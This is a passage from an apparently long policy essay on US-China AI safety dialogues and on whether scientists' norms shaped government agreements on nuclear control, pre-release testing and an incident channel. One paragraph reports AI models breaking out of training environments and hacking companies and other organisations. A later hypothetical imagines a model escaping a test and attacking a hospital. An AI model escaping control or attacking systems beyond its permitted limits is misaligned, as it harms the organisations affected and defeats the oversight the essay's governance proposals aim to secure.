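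*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a larger survey, from the summer of 2024, which asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Malicious use came first, with about 11 percent. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues think that surveys like Grace's give a misleading picture because they ask for the probability of a catastrophe, which leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. Both surveys' results can be accurate, even though they seem to contradict each other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may worry more about fraud because it is already happening.

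Compared with these figures, the Oxford signatories look unusual in warning that AI might threaten humanity's existence. The London signatories wrote mainly about malicious use, which was closer to their profession's views. Ordinary engineers should therefore be more willing to accept a norm against releasing models that help attackers than one based on fear of losing control.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Dialogues might therefore persuade people by explaining the research, but the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

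Evidence from inside China is thin. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) described concern about existential risk as the view of an influential minority of Chinese scholars. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, and 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, a view compatible with wanting strict safety tests. Only 8 percent of O'Donovan's respondents worked in China, and they had to answer in English. Apparently nobody has asked large samples of engineers in both countries whether a company should delay a model that fails a safety test. Such a survey would cost much less than a series of international meetings and would show how much agreement already exists for contact to build on.

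Chinese researchers also encounter Western arguments in China. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of three leading scientists and rejects the assumption that China has had no debate about these risks. One of the three, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the Beijing statement. A fellow at a British research centre later found more than 60 Chinese media articles about four recent Western essays on AI safety, as reported in AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. A Chinese engineer who talks about red lines may have got the idea from Yao, a translated essay or the news.

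### Quieter talks and joint writing

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held talks on AI and national security for seven years. Two of the American participants, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, discussed them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said the talks were a matter of mutual interest, "not of mutual trust". Both countries fear that AI could draw them into a war that neither wants, which gives them a reason to keep talking when relations are bad. This theory is more modest than the contact hypothesis because it doesn't require the participants to like each other.

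Edelman thinks such talks are useful because participants can explore ideas that their governments are free to disown. He said officials don't have time for a hundred hours of discussion and have to rely on outsiders for some of their ideas. IDAIS can't offer the same freedom when it publishes a statement with names attached. But an engineer at ByteDance can't learn from a private talk what colleagues elsewhere now expect. A norm for the whole profession has to become public eventually, so the two kinds of dialogue may be useful at different stages.

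Hass added that some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others achieve a lot. That is believable, since the Pugwash study group also took several meetings to change a few minds, but it makes the talks very hard to judge over a short period.

The Singapore Consensus is less demanding than the IDAIS statements, because it sets out priorities for safety research instead of limits on companies. Scientists drew up the first edition in 2025 and met again in May 2026 to extend it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants including researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. Companies may find it easier to send people to discuss research than to have them sign demands for regulation. At least three participants, including Hu, had signed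 IDAIS statements, so even this broader meeting overlapped partly with the IDAIS group.

Scientists write together at much greater length in the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which Bengio chaired, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists reviewers from organisations as different as RAND, the American research institute, and the African Centre for Technology Studies.

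Writing a report together probably exposes disagreements better than conversation does, because people who seem to agree with a speech may still object to a sentence in a draft. But it involves little personal contact if most contributors work on their own sections and exchange comments. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), so an engineer could accept all its findings and still see no duty to withhold a model. In Haas's terms, the report can give experts shared beliefs about causes and shared standards of evidence, but it leaves the policy project to groups such as IDAIS.

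### Claims of success and the charge of state messaging

FAR AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Ya-Qin Zhang as saying at the Venice meeting that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policy. Zhang knows Chinese policymaking far better than most foreigners do, but he also founded the series, and he didn't identify any policy. IDAIS also reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the Beijing red lines. Officials can express enthusiasm in front of Turing Award winners without committing to anything, and the report comes from the hosts.

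Another objection is that the meetings help the Chinese government look responsible. Tobin points out that some of the Chinese institutions represented in Venice are state-funded and advise the government. China's early delegations to Pugwash make the suspicion reasonable. But state connections also give participants access to the government, and a dialogue that avoided everyone close to the government would have little chance of influencing it.

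Demands that the government would rather not hear can help distinguish conviction from messaging. The call for a legal compact to delay dangerous models may be one. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed American executives' proposals to slow frontier development as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter from the American think tank SCSP (2026). The London signatories did not contradict the ministry outright, because they had asked for a narrower delay, covering only particular models with dangerous abilities. But people who only wanted to please Beijing would have had no need to raise the subject, and could have signed a statement about cooperation against terrorists.

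Tsinghua CISS makes a more conventional case for dialogue, in which experts would discuss testing and help the two governments communicate about serious incidents. The centre takes part in such talks and so stands to benefit from more of them, as do the Safe AI Forum and Brookings.

### IDAIS and Allport's four conditions

IDAIS gives Chinese and Western scientists fairly equal status. It has two founders from each side, with a Turing Award winner in each pair, and it publishes its statements in English and Chinese. Only four of the nineteen signatories in Oxford were based in China, but nearly half were in Shanghai. Participants are less equal after the meetings, because a Tsinghua professor has to be more careful than a Berkeley professor about criticising his own government in a newspaper.

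The common goal is at least as strong as it was at Pugwash. All the participants want to avoid losing control of AI, and since the Beijing meeting they have had specific limits to discuss. But the few who work at companies also have obligations to their employers that compete with this goal. Tang and Bowman could agree in Venice that developers should prove their systems safe, but each had good reason not to tell the other about progress on his company's next model.

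The scientists in these dialogues cooperate mostly by drafting joint statements. This is real work, and both sides must accept the result, but unlike the seismologists in Kazakhstan, they don't depend on each other to get an experiment running. IDAIS could come closer to that by having pairs of Chinese and Western researchers run the same safety test between meetings and bring the results. Both governments would have to consider the test harmless, which rules out much of the work on cyberattacks.

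Support from authorities is the weakest of the four. Chinese officials have received the scientists, and Chinese state-backed laboratories have hosted them, but this support doesn't extend to their most demanding requests. Shortly before meeting Xi in September 2026, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. A scientist who returns from London to argue for delaying a model has to persuade colleagues who have heard both governments reject a slowdown.

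## 2024 to 2026: Whether the scientists' norms reached governments

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024, seven months after the first IDAIS meeting. By November 2026 their presidents had declared that humans must control nuclear weapons, and their governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, the presidents had also agreed that humans should take part in other military decisions. Scientists and security experts had asked for similar measures in unofficial dialogues, but the governments had other reasons to agree to them.

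### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed official talks in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting achieved little, according to Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

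The mismatch was only partial, because China's science and industry ministries also took part, in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But Beijing seemed to treat the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Ryan Hass, the former American official in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, called the meeting "shambolic" on Brookings' podcast and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

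Unofficial experts were better prepared. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that Americans and Chinese with close government ties held more detailed talks in Thailand around the same time. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had already met nine times and was comparing the two governments' definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems". It hoped to make official talks easier, but the officials in Geneva still arrived with different agendas.

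In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before, and that he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand such weapons to AI. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would keep to the agreement, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not" (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

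### The gap and the three summits of 2026

China's account of a meeting in August 2024 pointed to a second round of AI talks, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted at the time, but the round didn't take place. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official conversation on the subject. The Tsinghua-Brookings talks continued during the gap, and IDAIS met three times.

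Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol on "best practices" to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI alongside trade in September. The presidents then met in Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

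*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two governments' almost identical announcements. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White House had said the two sides agreed to use Trump's term.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

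A day later Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries Reuters' report of the interview. The governments had promised to convene their dialogue by November, but neither this report nor EconoTimes' summary mentions a separate session of experts in Shenzhen.

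### Human control

If governments took a norm from scientists, it should appear in the scientists' statements first, and the governments should have copied something distinctive about it. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because Siddiqui and colleagues found that the two countries' own documents already overlapped substantially.

On nuclear weapons, unofficial experts agreed before the governments did. A few weeks before the Geneva talks, the organisers wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that both teams accepted that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents made a very similar statement that November.

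But the American government had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. The following year Sullivan announced that the White House would seek a global accord on this, according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. So the only government the experts could have persuaded was China's.

Beijing's objections seem to have been diplomatic. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language, so agreeing would have shown a difference between Beijing and Moscow. At a conference in Seoul, a few months after Chinese experts had accepted the principle, China declined to endorse a text that included it. Xi accepted the principle two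 months later. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan referred the question to the Chinese.

The talks may still have helped. If American negotiators knew that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the principle, they had more reason to keep trying for a year. The experts might also have reassured their own officials that the Americans weren't setting a trap. The organisers say one reason they worked discreetly was to help the governments gain the confidence to deal with each other. Officials rarely credit such talks in public, and no Chinese official has credited these.

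This would be a success for Track II more than for contact between scientists, because Brookings and Tsinghua brought together national security specialists. The IDAIS scientists had concentrated on what developers should never build.

Xi's broader call in July 2026 for countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" sounds closer to the scientists' concerns, and he used similar words in Washington and Shenzhen. But a Chinese government committee on AI governance had asked for the same thing in its ethical norms of September 2021, two years before IDAIS began. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) notes that "controllable" AI was also a goal of the governance initiative China announced in the autumn of 2023. So Chinese policy could have influenced the scientists' language as easily as the scientists could have influenced Xi's.

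The agreement on military decisions is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from Bessent. He first described it as covering any military decision, then as covering "major military actions". The second description would let each army use AI to choose targets in a small attack. In late November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

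### Testing before release

The Chinese and American governments both had rules on testing before they heard from IDAIS. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require developers to assess the security of many public chatbots and register them, though the early tests mostly checked for forbidden political content. In October 2023, Biden ordered American developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, a day before the Oxford signatories published their first statement.

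The American requirement ended in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had found serious weaknesses in widely used software, he set up voluntary reviews of how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. The government hasn't published the criteria, Reuters' Laurie Chen reports. Scientists met and issued statements throughout this period, but the American rules seem to have changed in response to elections and events.

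In May, Singer suggested that the two governments discuss how to test for extreme risks and organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave. In November, Bessent said he expected the governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer and others at American think tanks had proposed something similar. Singer also convenes unofficial talks with Chinese experts, so the idea may have come partly from contact with them, although Singer could have reached it by studying American practice.

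It is much less than the IDAIS scientists wanted. Bessent didn't mention the capability thresholds or the delays the scientists had asked for in London, and Trump has rejected calls to slow development. Neither government has copied the thresholds the way China copied scientists' conditions on gene editing, though the London statement dates only from April.

The US government has shown that it can hold a model back. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to Mythos and to a safeguarded version called Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. The government later lifted its restrictions on Fable but still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). These restrictions protected an American advantage as well as the public, and they give little indication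 of whether the government would accept a delay that helped China.

### Warning about incidents

The incident channel comes closest to what the scientists asked for. In Venice they asked states to prepare together for emergencies, and in London to share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders. The governments agreed to the channel five months after the London request.

In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then found that its models had compromised three other organisations. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of their tests, as the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recounts. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* links these incidents directly to the agenda for the September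 summit.

Officials hardly needed scientists to suggest a hotline, because Washington and Moscow had set one up in 1963. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* points out that this came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and that earlier nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing of substance. On this view, leaders agree once they are frightened. That fits the timing in 2026 well, but earlier talks can still determine what frightened leaders agree to, as they did with the partial test ban.

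Scientists could contribute most to the questions the governments have left open. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) writes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Suppose a Chinese model escapes from a test and attacks an American hospital. The Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether to admit it, and the Americans would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. An agreed definition of an incident would help, and Bucknall and colleagues rated such definitions among the safest things for rivals to work on. If the governments adopt a definition that scientists from both countries drafted together, that will be good evidence that the scientists influenced them.

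### People in both settings

Several Chinese participants in the dialogues are close enough to the government to carry ideas to it. Xue Lan, who has signed IDAIS statements, chaired the committee that published the 2021 ethical norms. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing statement and led the Chinese side of the talks with Brookings. Xi wrote to Andrew Yao in June 2024 to praise his two decades of teaching in China, so Yao has Xi's attention at least occasionally.

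These connections show that influence was possible, but not that it occurred. Xi's letter was about education, and Xue had worked on AI policy for years before he joined IDAIS. Fu is the best candidate for having carried the scientists' ideas to government, because she knew both diplomats and scientists and her group had discussed the exact principle that Xi accepted. But given her career, she could also have told the Americans only what her government already allowed. The same may be true of the Soviet delegates at Pugwash.

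The American members of IDAIS have no similar connection to Trump's government. Bessent, who did much of the preparation for the September summit, is a former hedge fund manager. The AI experts with the easiest access to Trump run companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk all attended the state dinner for Xi, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This is roughly what Evangelista's argument about open and closed states would predict.

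### What else moved the governments

The events of 2026 probably mattered most. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's 7 April announcement about Mythos the turning point for restarting official talks. The IDAIS scientists met in London the same month, so they and the governments may have reached similar positions because the same models worried them both.

National interest explains much of the rest. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that in 2024 each country already meant to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, and that the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so. Some American supporters of the new talks also say openly that they want information. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" because it lets Americans see what China is doing and where it is vulnerable (Chow 2026, *Renewed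 US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Gathering information is a sound reason to keep meeting, but it doesn't require the two sides to share a norm.

Company lobbying doesn't explain the channel well. OpenAI called for secure communication between governments only in the week of the summit, after Bessent had raised the channel with Chinese officials. Companies also failed to get the bigger measure some of them wanted, slower development of the most powerful models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for it, with support from Altman and Musk, and Trump answered that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

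Domestic politics gave each leader a reason to announce something modest. Biden was about to leave office in November 2024, and the nuclear statement was one of his last chances to show results with China. Trump had to respond to growing public worry about AI without appearing to hold American companies back, and announcing a telephone line was an easy way to do that. Xi could present China as the responsible power while Trump rejected international rules.

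Together, these explanations account for most of what the two governments agreed. The scientists may have made it easier to agree on nuclear weapons and supplied some of the agenda for talks on testing, but it is hard to find a promise that either government would have refused to make without them.

### Promises and words

A promise matters more if others can tell when a government breaks it. By that standard, the incident channel is the strongest result so far.

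| Norm | What the governments have said | What they have promised to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Both presidents affirmed it in 2024 | Nothing that the other side can check |
| Humans in other military decisions | Bessent reported an agreement in November 2026 | Unclear, since neither side has explained how it would work |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Nothing jointly; each country has its own reviews |
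| Warning about incidents | Both governments announced it in September 2026 | To set up a channel, with no published list of incidents |

The nuclear statement has outlasted the administration that negotiated it, at least in the sense that Trump's government now says that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Official talks, by contrast, stopped for two years. But keeping the promise has not yet required a sacrifice from either country, because no general wants to give up control of nuclear weapons to a machine. The promise would be tested if one side believed that the other could strike too fast for a human to respond.

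The channel could also turn out to have no substance. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observe in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. The governments could show they take the channel seriously by naming the offices that would answer a call and practising with a made-up incident.

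### Whether the obstacle is political

Xiao argues that the main obstacles to official progress are "less technical than political". Experts in IDAIS and other dialogues are already discussing many of the practical questions, but governments need a minimum of trust in each other to use the answers. Xiao asks both sides not to announce new sanctions just before a meeting, and wants scientists to be able to meet without worrying that doing so will make future travel harder. Xiao also criticises Beijing for never publishing a clear agenda for the talks.

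The record mostly supports this argument. In 2024 Chinese experts accepted the nuclear principle months before their government did, and Sullivan attributes the delay to Russia and distrust. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, which Xiao had advised against. However, the argument is convenient for Beijing, because Washington would have to hold back more sanctions than China would.

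Politics is also the main obstacle partly because the governments have agreed only to easy things. A hotline, for example, can be set up without inspecting data centres. A joint rule on delaying dangerous models would require each country to have some way of knowing that the other was complying, which is the problem that defeated the comprehensive test ban. Sullivan thinks compliance is harder to check for AI than for missiles, which inspectors can count. MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the problem by limiting the talks to an exchange of technical methods, and they explicitly advise against aiming for "shared norms".

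Xiao's most practical point is about an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the most advanced models best, but only governments can act in an international crisis. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building regular links between them and technical experts. Without those links, the official who answers the first call may not be able to tell an escaped model from a deliberate attack.
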